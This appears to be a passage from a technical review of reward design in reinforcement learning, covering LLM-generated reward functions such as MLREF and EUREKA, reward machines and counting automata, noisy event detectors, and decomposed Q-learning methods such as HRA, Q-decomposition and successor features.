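MLREF's reported gains over the better of the two systems are 25.2% in locomotion and 6.6% in manipulation. The locomotion gain depends entirely on one task, Franka Cabinet, where MLREF made a real improvement, scoring 0.997 against RF-Agent's 0.701. Normalising makes this result look much larger because it divides by the gap between the scores for the expert's reward function (0.11) and the task metric alone (0.04). That gap is only 0.07, so MLREF's normalised score is almost 14. Without this task, EUREKA comes first in locomotion. Chang and colleagues' system, which stores whole functions rather than separate terms, also solved Franka Cabinet, scoring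 1.000 with a different language model.

Of the ten manipulation tasks, MLREF had the best result on two and EUREKA on five. MLREF still had the higher average, mostly because of large leads over EUREKA on Kettle and Lift Underarm, where the results of EUREKA's five policies varied widely.

The researchers also removed parts of MLREF and repeated three of the tasks:

| Version | Average performance relative to full MLREF |
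|---|---|
| No library of terms | 73.2% |
| No calculated weights | 63.9% |
| No written analysis | 53.3% |
| GPT-4o in place of DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.9% |

Of the four changes, removing the library reduced performance the least. Nearly all of the loss was on one task, Block Stack, where success fell from 0.313 to 0.085. That drop is smaller than the standard deviation of the full system's results on the task, which was 0.244. On the other two tasks, the version without a library kept 92% and 100% of the full system's performance.

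Evidence is mixed on whether language models benefit from seeing each reward term separately. Ma and colleagues found that EUREKA's average score fell by 28.6% without its log of each term. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found no clear benefit from feedback on each term, or from always building on the best function so far. However, it did not include MLREF, and it used a much newer model, which may need less help.

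Liu and colleagues' strongest claim is that MLREF's search is stable. In their plots of the best score in each round, MLREF starts lower than EUREKA on average but improves steadily, while EUREKA levels off. They show two tasks in detail, Shadow Hand and Catch Abreast, on which the scores of EUREKA and RF-Agent swing sharply. Yet MLREF came last in the final test on both tasks. An erratic search can still do well if it saves its best result, as EUREKA does. Rollback makes the search steadier, but the quality of the best reward function matters more.

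### Two terms that rise together

A high correlation does not show that a term helped the robot learn. Imagine a running robot with one term for speed and another for swinging its arms:

| Stage of training | Task metric | Speed term | Arm-swing term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

Both terms have a correlation of exactly 1 with the metric. The speed term may have taught the robot to run, with its arms swinging as a side effect, or the arm-swing term may have taught it to balance, which made running possible. The log would be the same in either case. Smoothing the curves, shifting them in time or comparing their changes cannot show which happened, because the two terms stay in proportion throughout. MLREF would give them equal correlation shares, and only the language model's judgement could separate them.

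The direct way to test a reward term is to remove it and train again. *PGTT* (2025) did this with a legged robot climbing stairs. Without a term that rewarded the robot for moving its feet in a set rhythm, its success rate fell from 83.4% to 75.5%. Without a penalty on foot contact, it fell only to 82.6%. However, testing all five terms of every reward function this way would raise MLREF's training runs per task from 81 to 486, whereas correlations can be computed from the existing logs without more training. Another option is to learn a separate Q-function for each term.

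Correlation is especially unreliable for terms that prevent harm. When a fall penalty works, as the H1's does, its logged value stops changing and so doesn't correlate with anything. Liu and colleagues advise the model to consider rescaling or removing terms whose values barely change. The problem could be worse for a term that rewards gentle contact. If the robot handles objects more roughly as it gets faster, the term's value falls while the task metric rises, so MLREF lowers the term's weight just as it becomes more important.

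The task metric can also hide a problem. *CriticHack* (2026) studied robots trained with a reward model that judges images, and found that a robot can succeed more often while also acting on the wrong object more often. A term that caused both changes would correlate highly with success.

### What MLREF reuses and what it checks

MLREF starts every task with an empty library and makes three independent runs at each task, so it reuses terms only between the rounds of a single run. By contrast, designers use the functions in hand-written libraries such as Isaac Lab's for many robots. Liu and colleagues do not test whether MLREF's terms would transfer. Some probably could, such as a penalty on jerky movement, but each term takes its inputs from the variables of one environment, so someone would have to match those inputs to the new environment's variables.

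The specifications make the library easier to read, but MLREF does not test whether each function rewards the behavior in its description. Liu and colleagues require each function's name and inputs to match its specification, and training reveals code that crashes.

An example from Ma and colleagues shows how this can go wrong. EUREKA wrote a reward function for a robot hand turning an object, with a term named "angular_velocity_penalty". When the object's speed ω is above 0.5, the reward loses

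0.2 × exp(−5(ω − 0.5))

At a speed of 0.6 the penalty is 0.12, but at 1.5 it is 0.001. The code penalises slow spinning far more than fast spinning, which is the opposite of what the function's name suggests. The function would still satisfy all of MLREF's requirements for names and inputs. A reviewer could find the mistake by running it on one slow object and one fast one.

RF-Agent has a partial remedy. Gao and colleagues found that code can deviate from the plan behind it, so they have the language model read the finished code and write a new description. An accurate description of this term would show that the penalty shrinks as the object spins faster, but a person or another model would still have to identify this as wrong for a speed penalty.

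## Rewards written as finite automata

Most of the reward terms described so far score a single step, for example by how fast a robot is moving or how close its gripper is to a handle. Some tasks also depend on the order of steps. To deliver coffee to an office, a robot must fetch the coffee before it goes there. In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) write rewards for such tasks as a finite automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them.

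### A coffee delivery as a machine

Their running example is an office drawn as a grid. The agent moves up, down, left or right. It picks up coffee by entering a cell with a coffee machine, delivers it by entering the office cell, and breaks a decoration by stepping on it. The task is to deliver coffee without breaking anything.

A reward machine has five parts:

- **U**, a finite set of states, one of which, u₀, is the starting state.
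- **F**, a set of terminal states, which end the episode.
- **P**, a set of propositions, which are statements that are true or false at each step, such as "the agent is at a coffee machine".
- **δᵤ(u, σ)**, the transition function, which gives the next machine state from the current state u and the set σ of propositions that are true.
- **δᵣ(u, σ)**, the reward function, which gives the reward for the step.

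For the coffee task, two working states are enough:

| Machine state | What is true | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (no coffee yet) | At a decoration | End | 0 |
| u₀ | At a coffee machine | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | Anything else | u₀ | 0 |
| u₁ (coffee fetched) | At a decoration | End | 0 |
| u₁ | At the office, not at a decoration | End | 1 |
| u₁ | Anything else | u₁ | 0 |

In a more general version, δᵣ assigns a reward function to each machine state, so the reward can be one weighted sum while the agent fetches the coffee and a different one while it carries the coffee.

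A labelling function, L(s, a, s′), takes the environment's state before a move, the action and the state afterwards, and returns the set of propositions that are now true. In the gridworld it looks up the agent's cell, but on a real robot it would probably involve a camera and a trained classifier.

Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, give an episode of four moves on a version of this map:

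| Move | Cell | Propositions true | Machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (4, 6) | None | u₀ | 0 |
| Left | (3, 6) | Coffee | u₁ | 0 |
| Right | (4, 6) | None | u₁ | 0 |
| Down | (4, 5) | None | u₁ | 0 |
| Down | (4, 4) | Office | End | 1 |

The agent is in cell (4, 6) twice. It should go left the first time to get coffee, and down the second time towards the office. A policy that receives only the agent's position gets the same input both times. The reward can't be determined from position and action alone either, because the final move earns 1 with coffee and 0 without it. Such a reward is non-Markovian, meaning it depends on the history as well as the current state and action. Adding the last few observations to the policy's input would not always help, since the agent may have fetched the coffee any number of steps ago.

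The solution is to add the machine's state to the observation. Together with the agent's move, the pair (s, u) determines the reward and the probability of each next pair, so standard algorithms work again. The grid has 12 × 9 = 108 cells and the machine has two working states, which makes 216 pairs. The one added observation channel records whether the agent has fetched the coffee.

### Three ways to learn from the structure

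A reward function is usually a black box to the learning algorithm, even though a person wrote it. Toro Icarte and colleagues instead give the algorithm the finite automaton that defines the reward, and use it in three ways.

**Counterfactual experience.** Suppose the agent enters the office without coffee. An ordinary learner records that this move earned no reward in u₀. The counterfactual method also looks up what the same move would have earned in every other machine state. In u₁ it would have earned 1 and ended the episode. If the Q-value of that move in u₁ was 0 and the learning rate is 0.5, the Q-value rises to 0.5, although the agent has never carried coffee. The invented experience is accurate because the machine's state doesn't affect where the move takes the agent. With a table of Q-values, the method still converges to the best policy. It requires a learning algorithm, such as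 Q-learning, that can use experience the current policy did not produce.

**Task decomposition.** The algorithm trains a separate small policy for each transition between machine states, such as "get from u₀ to u₁", and a higher-level policy that chooses among them. The agent often learns quickly this way, but each small policy is trained to finish its own stage as soon as possible. A policy for fetching coffee, for example, goes to the nearest coffee machine, even when using another one would make the whole trip to the office shorter.

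**Automatic shaping.** The machine can also supply the potentials for potential-based shaping. The algorithm treats the machine as a small task in which the agent can trigger any event, and calculates the best return from each state. With γ = 0.9, the best return is 0.9 from u₀ and 1 from u₁. The potentials are the negatives of these values, with 0 for terminal states. For each step without an event, the agent then receives 0.9 × (−0.9) + 0.9 = 0.09 in u₀ and 0.1 in u₁, which gives it a small incentive to fetch the coffee.

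Under the shaped rewards, every policy that never delivers the coffee collects the same discounted total from u₀, 0.9, and only a delivery adds to it. Breaking a decoration in u₀ earns the 0.9 in one step, while waiting there forever earns 0.09/(1 − 0.9) = 0.9. A reviewer who sees the reward for a broken decoration in a log might take it for a serious bug, but the agent gains no more from it than from waiting.

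### Results in grids and on a running robot

In the office grid, Toro Icarte and colleagues trained agents on four tasks at once and repeated the experiment 60 times. Counterfactual experience quickly led to optimal policies and clearly beat ordinary Q-learning on the same pairs of cell and machine state. Decomposition was faster at first but led to worse final policies. Counterfactual experience had a much larger advantage over ordinary Q-learning in a Minecraft-like grid with ten tasks, where rewards were rarer.

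One set of experiments used Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot with six joints. Its first task was to run back and forth between two points, with a reward of 1,000 per lap and a small penalty for using force. By the end of training, agents with counterfactual experience averaged 9 laps in 1,000 steps, and those with decomposition averaged about 6. The ordinary learner did no better than random after 30 million steps and more than three days of computation.

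The order reversed on another task, in which the robot had to run past a series of markers to a distant finish and only the finish earned the large reward. With decomposition, the robot reached the finish in fewer than 90 steps. With counterfactual experience, it took 120 steps in some runs, and the method was unreliable because a robot that never gets near the finish has no useful experience to reuse.

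Both methods need more computation, since they make many updates for each real step. In a continuous world where the agent had to touch coloured balls in set orders, training on ten tasks took 3.1 hours with the ordinary learner, 23.4 with counterfactual experience and 37.1 with decomposition. Automatic shaping helped Q-learning in the grids, with or without counterfactual experience, but not in the continuous environments.

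The laps also show that stages specified separately can still affect each other. The counterfactual agent learned to slow down before each turning point so that it could turn quickly. Its behaviour on the way out therefore depended on the reward for coming back, and editing the return stage could change its behaviour in both directions. The decomposed agent ran to the turning point at full speed and overshot. Because its stages were more independent, it completed about three fewer laps than the counterfactual agent.

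### What an auditor can check

The table for the coffee task has six rows, and a reviewer who cannot program can read it. Because the machine is finite, a short program can also check that every combination of machine state and set of true propositions has exactly one next state and one reward. The office has eight propositions, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible sets for each machine state, or 512 combinations in all.

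The program finds unreachable states by starting at u₀, following every transition and listing the states it reaches. Any state not on the list is dead code, perhaps left over from an edit. The same search run backwards from the successful ending lists the states from which the agent can still succeed; from any other state, it can't. These checks cover only the diagram, so they don't catch a transition that requires the agent to be at the office and the coffee machine at once, even if no cell in the building contains both.

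An auditor can also compare the machine with a written requirement. Existing tools translate some formal languages, including versions of linear temporal logic, into reward machines. Linear temporal logic can express requirements such as "never step on a decoration before the delivery". A program can then run the translated machine alongside the original and search for a sequence of events on which their rewards differ. If the machines have m and n states, the program needs to examine at most m × n pairs of states.

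Such a comparison could reveal a questionable feature even in the small coffee machine. Breaking a decoration earns 0, the same as never delivering, so the agent is penalized no more for damage than for a failed delivery. Suppose a route past a decoration saves two steps but might break it. With γ = 0.9, this route has the higher expected return whenever the risk of breakage is below 1 − 0.9² = 19%. If damage is worse than failure under the written requirement, the machine needs a negative reward in two of its rows. Parac and colleagues use −1 for failures of this kind.

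Checking a reward machine cannot reveal an outcome that the designer forgot to penalise, and Toro Icarte and colleagues acknowledge that reward hacking remains possible.

### Tasks that need counting

A finite automaton has finite memory, so it can distinguish only histories that regular expressions can describe. These expressions cover sequences, loops, alternatives and prohibitions. The automaton can count up to a fixed limit by using a separate state for each number, but it cannot count indefinitely.

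*Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) removes this restriction by adding counters. A transition can add to or subtract from a counter, and can depend on whether the counter is zero. In the paper's example, the letter A appears in a grid and turns into B after the agent has visited it N times, where N varies between episodes. The agent must then visit B once and C exactly N times. No reward machine can express this task for every N, but a machine with two working states and one counter can. If N is 2, the counter rises from 0 to 2 over the visits to A, stays at 2 on the visit to B, and falls back to 0 over the visits to C, after which the agent earns a reward of 1.

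Bester and colleagues prove that any reward machine can be rewritten as a counting automaton with the same number of states and transitions, so the extension does not complicate simple tasks. But the counters can make auditing harder. An automaton with two counters can simulate any computer program, so no general method can decide whether such an automaton will ever reach a given state. Bester and colleagues assume a maximum episode length, which limits the counters and makes this check possible, though there may be many more cases to examine.

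### When the detectors are wrong

The guarantees above assume that the labelling function is always right, which Toro Icarte and colleagues call unrealistic for many real problems. Even after confirming that the machine gives reward only for coffee delivered to the office, a reviewer does not know whether the classifier recognises coffee.

Accuracy figures for detectors can be misleading when events are rare. Parac and colleagues consider a sensor that is right 99% of the time both when the agent is at a coffee machine and when it is not. Only 2 of the 108 cells have coffee machines. When the sensor reports coffee, the probability that it is right is

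(0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65

About a third of the reports are false alarms, and each could move the machine to u₁ with no coffee in hand.

*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen et al., 2024) compares three ways of tracking the machine's state with an unreliable detector. The agents trained on correct rewards but had to act on the detector's output, as they would after deployment.

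| Method | What the detector provides | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | A yes or no for each event | One wrong answer puts the machine in the wrong state for the rest of the episode |
| Independent belief updating | A probability for each event | Repeated readings of the same thing count as new evidence |
| Temporal dependency modelling | A probability for each machine state, based on the whole history | Needs training data for that particular machine |

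A gold-mining task shows the problem with repeated readings. The robot must dig up gold and take it to a depot, but it cannot reliably distinguish gold from pyrite. Suppose it assigns a cell a 30% chance of containing gold. If it digs there k times and treats the digs as independent, it calculates a probability of 1 − 0.7ᵏ that it has found gold, which is 51% after two digs and 83% after five. The correct probability remains 30%, because every dig is in the same cell, which either contains gold or does not.

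The trained agents acted on these mistakes. With independent updating, the robot kept digging in the same cell. In another task, a cleaning agent often stayed in the foyer while its estimated probability that the kitchen was clean kept rising. With the naive method, a driving agent often reversed through red lights, which its forward-facing camera could not see. In all three cases the reward was correct, but the observation channel misreported the machine's state.

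Temporal dependency modelling avoided these failures. In all four test environments it did about as well as an agent with perfect labels, while agents with memory but no reward machine made little progress. In three of the environments, its detector was a neural network trained beforehand on 2,000 labelled episodes. Li and colleagues also tried GPT-4o, without extra training, as an event detector on images of the traffic task. Combined with either of the simpler methods, it tracked the machine's state nearly as well as a purpose-built detector.

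The best method gives up some of the modularity that made reward machines attractive. Its network predicts the states of one particular machine, so a designer who adds a state has to retrain it, whereas a detector for "red light" can be reused in any machine that uses that event. At deployment, the network's predictions also replace the readable transition rules, so an auditor who has checked the rules still has to test whether the predictions match them.

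### Learning the machine from noisy events

Another group of researchers tried to learn the reward machine itself from unreliable detections. Parać, Nodari and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels*, introduced a method called Prob-IRM, and the 2026 paper extends it to neural-network policies and continuous environments. The method repeats four steps:

1. The agent acts, and the method records a probability for every event at every step.
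2. It samples several definite event sequences from each record. If coffee had a probability of 0.65 at some step, about 65% of the samples include it there.
3. A logic-based learning program looks for a short machine that explains most of these sequences, with a larger penalty for missing the common ones.
4. The policy trains with the estimated probability of each machine state as an input. If the machine predicts too many episode outcomes wrongly, the method learns a new machine and restarts the policy.

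The method assumes that someone can say with certainty whether each episode ended in success, ended in failure or remained unfinished.

The 2024 version used tables of Q-values and worked only in the office grid. When every relevant sensor was noisy, it became impractically slow if detections were correct less than about 75% of the time. In the 2026 version's main experiments, noise usually affected only the sensor for the first required event, with detections correct 100%, 90% or 80% of the time. Prob-IRM matched a handwritten machine on most tasks, although it took longer to learn some. It did worse than the handwritten machine on the hardest office task, visiting four locations in order, when detections were correct 80% of the time. An earlier method that ignored noise did much worse than Prob-IRM whenever detections were unreliable.

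Performance was worse on longer tasks. With sensors that were 80% accurate, it was high for sequences of up to three locations, began to fall at four and collapsed at five. If each detection is right 80% of the time, three in a row are right 51% of the time and five only 33%, so the method has few clean examples to learn from. Parac and colleagues also replaced the artificial noise with simple trained classifiers, which recognised coffee well (average F1 score 0.94) but decorations poorly (0.59). F1 combines misses and false alarms, and 1 is perfect. Both the learned and the handwritten machines then led to noticeably worse policies.

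In one experiment, the learned machine outperformed the correct, handwritten one. The sensors for coffee, the office and decorations were all noisy. The handwritten machine gave a small probability of success at every step, in case the coffee and office sensors had both missed something. That probability accumulated over a long episode, and the method ended the episode too early. The learned machine let the probability build up more slowly. An auditor who compared it with the written task would mark it as wrong, but its error compensated for the sensor noise. Anyone who later installed better sensors would have to reconsider the machine as well.

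Prob-IRM also calculates the reward from its beliefs, so the agent earns reward as the estimated probability of success rises. Because Prob-IRM treats repeated readings as independent, an agent could in principle earn reward by staying where a detector misfires. Parac and colleagues show that the estimated probability that the agent has coffee can rise from 65% to 96% while it stands still for two more steps, but they report that this had little effect in their experiments.

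A learned machine can also omit part of the task. Suppose the task is to bring coffee to the office, and the only way into the office is through the coffee room. Every successful episode then passes through both rooms, so the smallest machine that fits the data rewards reaching the office without requiring coffee. If someone later opens another door to the office, the agent will earn full reward for arriving without coffee.

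## One learner per reward term in Ms. Pac-Man

*Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) divides a task by reward term, rather than into stages as a reward machine does, and trains a separate Q-function for each term. The method, HRA, was tested on the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, in which the player moves through a maze, eating pellets for points and avoiding four ghosts. Eating a power pellet briefly turns the ghosts blue, and the player can then eat them for extra points.

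### Adding Q-values instead of rewards

HRA starts from a reward that is a sum of terms and gives each term its own learner. All the learners train on the same stream of experience, but each counts only its own term. At every step, an aggregator adds up their component Q-functions,

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₙ(s, a)

and the agent takes the action with the highest total.

Using one learner per reward term gives each learner a much smaller problem. To value one pellet, a learner needs only the character's position and whether the pellet is still there. Van Seijen and colleagues estimate that the game has about 10⁷⁷ possible states, while each of their learners deals with about 1,000.

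Each learner's target includes the discounted value of the next action, and the designer has to choose which action to assume. With a greedy target, each learner k uses the action that is best for its own term:

target = Rₖ + γ max Qₖ(s′, a′)

A random target averages over all the actions, as if the agent were about to move at random. The agent still takes the action with the highest total, and because these values still rise as it approaches a pellet, it does not wander.

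Van Seijen and colleagues first compared HRA with DQN, a standard value-based method, on a 10 × 10 grid with five fruits to collect. With the same neural network, HRA performed clearly better than DQN, and it did best with the random target. HRA improved further when each learner received only the agent's position and the state of its own fruit. DQN got worse with the same restricted network, so dividing the observation helped only when the reward was divided too.

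### How much the designers built in

In Ms. Pac-Man, HRA scored well above the human player used for comparison:

| Player | Fixed start | Random start |
|---|---|---|
| HRA | **25,304** | **23,770** |
| Human | 15,693 | 15,375 |
| Best earlier learning algorithm | 6,673 | 2,251 |
| A3C with object positions | 2,423 | 589 |
| A3C with pixels | 2,168 | 626 |

In the random-start test, the game begins at a point from a human player's game. Van Seijen and colleagues trained A3C, an actor-critic method, on 800 million frames and HRA on about 150 million.

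HRA had a lot of help from its designers:

- Software extracted the position of each object from the screen and put it into one of 11 observation channels.
- The learners estimated the value of reaching each place on the map, using the random target. The Q-values for a pellet or ghost were those of its current location, times a multiplier. There were nearly 1,800 of these location learners, and they stored their values in tables instead of neural networks.
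- The designers set the multipliers by hand: 10 for a pellet, 50 for a power pellet, 200 for a fruit and 1,000 for a blue ghost. The first two match the game's points exactly, but fruits are really worth between 100 and 5,000.
- They added a penalty of 1,000 for touching a ghost, which costs a life but no points.

A3C did little better with object positions than with pixels, so the extracted positions alone do not explain HRA's lead. But A3C also lacked the location tables and multipliers, so the comparison cannot show how much of the lead came from dividing the reward.

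The terms also interfered with each other when summed. In an early version, the score climbed to about 10,000 and then fell with further training. Near the end of a level, only a few pellets still added to the total, but the ghosts' negative values were as large as before, so the agent avoided ghosts and did not finish the level. The designers fixed this by rescaling the combined value of everything edible to between 0 and 1 and changing the ghost multiplier from −1,000 to −10. As a result, a pellet's weight relative to a ghost depends on what else is left to eat.

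Van Seijen and colleagues also report reaching the game's maximum score of 999,990, above the human record of 266,330. To do this, they added a component that memorised successful sequences of actions and replayed them whenever the same level came up. Replaying works because the game is deterministic and the test always starts in the same way, so the score is not evidence that the agent had learned to play that well in general.

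### Three fruits and an agent that waits

The greedy target has a flaw that the random target avoids. Suppose an agent stands at the junction of a T-shaped corridor, with three fruits each one step away, to the left, to the right and up. Each fruit is worth 1 and γ is 0.9. The agent can also wait, for example by walking into the wall below.

| Action | Left fruit | Right fruit | Upper fruit | Total |
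|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go left | 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 2.62 |
| Wait | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | **2.7** |

If the agent goes left, it eats the left fruit at once. It could then walk back and reach the right fruit two steps later, so the learner for that fruit outputs 0.9² = 0.81, as does the learner for the upper fruit. If the agent waits, every fruit is still one step away, so each learner outputs 0.9. Waiting has the higher total, and because it leaves the situation unchanged, the agent keeps waiting and never eats anything.

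Each number is correct for a single learner that is about to take control of the agent, but the sum is wrong because the agent cannot go in three directions at once. Collecting all three fruits as quickly as possible is worth 1 + 0.81 + 0.656 = 2.47, since the agent needs two steps to get from one fruit to the next. An auditor reading the learners' values would expect 0.9 from every fruit, although the agent will collect none of them. Showing people component Q-functions as explanations, as Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) did in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, could mislead them in the same way.

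Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, call such a state an attractor. In an attractor, the best total the agent can get by acting is lower than the discounted sum of what each learner could get on its own:

max over a of [Q₁(s, a) + … + Qₙ(s, a)] < γ [max Q₁(s, a) + … + max Qₙ(s, a)]

In the corridor, the left side is 2.62 and the right side is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. They analyse a similar layout with the fruits one step farther away, which multiplies both sides by γ and so doesn't change which is larger. Waiting scores higher whenever 3γ is greater than 1 + 2γ², which holds for any γ between 0.5 and 1.

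Waiting scores strictly higher than the other options, so breaking ties at random would not help. The agent can also move around within a group of attractors without ever reaching a goal.

A lower discount factor removes the problem. With γ = 0.4, going left scores 1.32 and waiting scores 1.2. Laroche and colleagues prove that an agent with four actions has no attractors if γ is at most 1/3, provided that moves are deterministic and reversible and no reward is negative. However, such a low discount factor leaves distant rewards with almost no value. At γ = 1/3, a fruit ten steps away is worth less than 0.0001.

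They tested these predictions in Pac-Boy, a small maze game with up to 75 fruits and two ghosts that move at random. With greedy targets and γ = 0.9, the agent went straight to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. With γ = 0.4 it played almost perfectly, but when the researchers added noise to the rewards, the learners could reliably detect only nearby fruits.

Random targets create no attractors, because the learners' values then add up to exactly the Q-function of a random policy. In the corridor, going left scores 1.67 and waiting scores 1.46. But random targets also make the agent too cautious. A randomly moving agent next to a ghost would probably bump into it, so the learners rate the area as dangerous even though the real agent could pass safely. In Pac-Boy, the agent with random targets rarely collected all the fruits. Laroche and colleagues identify this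 caution as the reason HRA needed rescaling to finish levels in Ms. Pac-Man.

### Learners that evaluate the actual policy

Stuart Russell and Andrew Zimdars had already proposed a remedy in 2003, under the name Q-decomposition. Each learner still counts only its own term, but it evaluates the policy that the whole agent follows:

target = Rₖ + γQₖ(s′, a′)

Here a′ is the action the agent actually takes next, whichever learner it suits. This learning rule is called Sarsa. Suppose the agent in the corridor eats the left fruit, then the upper one, then the right one. The learners' values become:

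| Action | Left fruit | Upper fruit | Right fruit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go left | 1 | 0.81 | 0.66 | **2.47** |
| Wait one step, then go left | 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 2.22 |

Waiting now delays every fruit by one step, and the total for going left equals its true value. The learners' values add up correctly because they are all based on the same future.

Later researchers used the same idea with other learning rules. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) describes RD², a deep-learning method whose learners all assume that the next action is the one with the highest total value. Laroche and colleagues tested a similar rule in Pac-Boy. With γ = 0.9, it led to almost perfect play, and it did better than greedy targets with γ = 0.4 even when the noise in its rewards had 100 times the variance.

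The remedy makes the learners less independent. Removing the upper fruit, for example, lets the agent reach the right-hand fruit sooner. The value that the right-hand fruit's learner assigns to going left then rises from 0.66 to 0.81, even though its reward term is unchanged. Changing one weight can also alter the agent's route, and then all the learners may have to update their values. With greedy or random targets, by contrast, a learner's values do not depend on the other terms, so a designer can add or delete a learner without retraining the rest.

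The learners may also need to observe more. The learner for the right fruit can't predict when the agent will arrive without knowing whether the upper fruit is still there. Laroche and colleagues prove that their rule leads to the best policy if every learner receives the full state, but then the learners no longer have the small, simple problems that made HRA attractive. In Pac-Boy, each learner received only the agent's position and the state of its own fruit. The proof doesn't cover this case, but training converged in all their experiments.

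### Combining terms written by different people

Even when the learners evaluate the right policy, their values have to be in comparable units before anyone can add them. Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, consider a simulated rabbit that has to find food and avoid a wolf, with a separate learner for each goal. Suppose the food lies near the wolf and the learners report these values:

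| Action | Food learner | Wolf learner | Total | Total with food values × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the food | 0.9 | −0.5 | 0.4 | **8.5** |
| Away from it | 0.7 | 0.5 | **1.2** | 7.5 |

The rabbit should move away from the wolf. If the programmer who wrote the food term had made its rewards ten times as large, the rabbit would go towards the wolf, even though neither term is wrong on its own.

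In 2006, Sooraj Bhat, Charles Isbell and Michael Mateas argued that no method of combining learners can fully solve this problem. They treated the learners as voters and the agent's action as the result of an election. As Simpkins and Isbell summarise the argument, a good rule for choosing actions should meet five conditions:

1. It works for any set of learners, whatever they prefer.
2. If every learner prefers the same action, the agent takes that action.
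3. The choice between two actions does not depend on whether a third is available.
4. Rescaling one learner's Q-values does not change the choice, since separately written terms may use different units.
5. No learner gets its way all the time.

With three or more actions, no rule can meet all five. This follows from a version of the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting.

The third and fourth conditions do most of the work. Suppose a learner values action A at 10 and action B at 2. Multiplying its values by 0.0125 and adding 0.175 changes them to 0.3 and 0.2. If the choice must stay the same after any such change, the rule cannot use how strongly the learner prefers A, only the fact that it does. (Rescaling has to include adding a constant here. Otherwise a rule that multiplied the learners' values together would meet all the conditions whenever those values were positive.)

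The rule can then use only rankings, and majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose one learner prefers A to B to C, another prefers B to C to A, and a third prefers C to A to B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so majority voting produces no winner. Arrow's theorem shows that every other rule based on rankings also violates one of the conditions.

A simple sum of Q-values violates only the fourth condition. One can object that this condition is unreasonable when the terms already share a scale. The rules of Ms. Pac-Man make a power pellet worth five ordinary pellets, so multiplying the power-pellet term by 10 would be a mistake. Simpkins and Isbell accept that Q-decomposition reaches the best overall policy if the reward scales are comparable.

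The reply works for terms like these, but it covers fewer cases than it seems to. Even in Ms. Pac-Man, the points do not determine how many pellets a life is worth, so the designers had to choose the ghost penalty themselves. Most terms in a robot's reward are more like the ghost penalty than the pellets, because speed, torque and falls have no natural exchange rate. The weights provide one, but whoever sets them has to consider all the terms together, so the terms are no longer fully independent.

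Simpkins and Isbell keep the fourth condition and relax the fifth. Their method, Arbi-Q, adds an arbitrator that learns which learner should choose the action in each state. The arbitrator has its own reward. For the rabbit, this is 1 for finding food, 0 for meeting the wolf and 0.5 for any other step. When the researchers multiplied the wolf reward term by 10, the rabbit that used summed Q-values settled at a lower score, but Arbi-Q's performance did not fall.

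Arbi-Q puts the trade-off between food and safety in one short reward function, which is convenient for an auditor, but someone still has to write that function. The agent always takes one learner's favourite action, so it cannot choose a compromise that both learners rank second.

### Reusing learned values under new weights

A practical drawback of Q-decomposition is that the learners' values go out of date when a designer changes the weights. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) offers a way to reuse earlier learning when the reward changes but the environment does not. In this method, the reward is a weighted sum of n features, with weights w₁ to wₙ. The features can be the unweighted reward terms.

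For a fixed policy π, the successor feature ψₖ(s, a) is the expected discounted total of feature k after taking action a and then following π. It is a component Q-function without its weight. The policy's full Q-function is therefore

Q(s, a) = w₁ψ₁(s, a) + w₂ψ₂(s, a) + … + wₙψₙ(s, a)

If the weights change, the new Q-values take one line of arithmetic and no further experience.

These numbers only give the value of an old policy under the new weights. To get a better policy, Barreto and colleagues use generalised policy improvement. The agent keeps several old policies. In each state, it calculates the value of taking each action and then following each old policy, and takes the action with the highest of these values. It repeats the calculation at every step, so it can switch between policies.

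Imagine an agent with one policy trained to collect apples and another trained to collect oranges. In some state, its successor features might be:

| Action, then policy | Apples | Oranges | Value if both are worth 1 | Value if oranges are worth −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then apple policy | 2.0 | 1.0 | **3.0** | 1.0 |
| Right, then apple policy | 1.6 | 0.2 | 1.8 | **1.4** |
| Left, then orange policy | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 | −1.3 |
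| Right, then orange policy | 0.4 | 2.4 | 2.8 | −2.0 |

The agent goes left when both fruits are worth 1. When oranges become harmful, it goes right without new training, although the apple policy alone would go left.

The method also avoids the trap in the corridor. HRA with greedy targets adds up the values of the best future for each fruit, even if those futures are incompatible. Generalised policy improvement totals the fruit rewards under each old policy and uses the highest total. Suppose the agent has three old policies, each of which walks to one fruit and stops. Going left and then following the policy for the upper fruit is worth 1 + 0.81 = 1.81. Waiting and then following any of the three is worth 0.9, so the agent goes left. It repeats the calculation at each step and collects all three fruits.

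Barreto and colleagues prove that, under the new weights, the resulting policy is at least as good in every state as the best of the old policies. The guarantee holds before any new training, provided that the environment responds to actions as before, the discount factor stays the same, and the new reward is a weighted sum of the same features. If a designer adds a new term, someone has to measure it under each old policy first.

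The successor features must also be accurate. If the estimated Q-values can be wrong by up to ε, the guarantee weakens by as much as 2ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, an error of 0.1 could weaken the guarantee by 2 points.

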